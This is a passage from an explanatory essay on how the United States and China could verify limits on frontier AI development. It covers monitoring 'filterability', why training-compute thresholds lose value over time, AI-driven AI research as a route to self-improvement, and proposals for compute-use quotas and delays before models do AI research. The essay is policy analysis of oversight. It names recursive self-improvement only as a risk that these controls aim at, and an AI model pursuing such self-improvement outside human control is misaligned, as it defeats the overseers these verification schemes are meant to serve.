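Daley takes these methods seriously and wants any monitoring system to have "filterability". This means the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they ignored the rest. Daley cites a recent study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says the study does not show that a whole system facing a hostile government would have this property.

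Daley's argument is strongest against methods that need broad access, such as inspections and detailed logs. It is weaker against a device that gives one answer a day, which leaves a rival's analysts much less to work with. Such a device would not stop ordinary spying, and no proof can settle how much remaining doubt Washington or Beijing should accept. Daley suggests that both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating a system must catch, let independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the margins of error. Opponents could still object, but they would have to base their objections on measured weaknesses. Lucid's pilot comes close to this method, though it would mean more to Beijing if Chinese engineers took part in the attacks.

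### What a limit on training compute misses

All of these methods count or observe computing because computing is easier to measure than danger. Daley defends training compute as a near-term target because a large run needs many chips and leaves evidence before the model is finished. However, Daley expects compute to become a worse guide over time.

One reason is better training methods. If researchers keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The inconspicuous 10,000-chip site could then produce it in 32 days instead of 290. To keep up, the two governments would have to lower the threshold at the same rate, and each cut would extend monitoring to more data centres that have little to do with frontier AI.

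The other reason is that developers can make a model more capable after its main training run, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. A limit on training does not prevent this, and it does little to stop a developer from using thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research, which is the route to self-improvement that worried people in 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on the research itself, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organisations that declare high-risk work. Such limits address the danger more directly, but research is hard to monitor because it can happen wherever there are researchers and a moderate number of chips.

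AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting how companies use their computing power. A government could require each company to use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety research is difficult to tell from other research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent. It could still cheat by doing ordinary research with that share, but its competitors would benefit from the published work.

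A second proposal would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, and it fits the purpose of the declare-and-hold agreement better than a cap on training does. To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what a company's models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with employee-level access could do this.

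That may be realistic for METR staff inside an American company. Between the United States and China, it would mean each country letting its rival's inspectors, or people the rival trusts, watch the daily work of its most valuable laboratories. Reading a power meter would require far less access. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would be even harder for the two countries to share, because it limits risk directly, for example to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Assessors who know a company well could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of that risk, and neither government would halt its own developers on the basis of a higher estimate from the other side's assessors.
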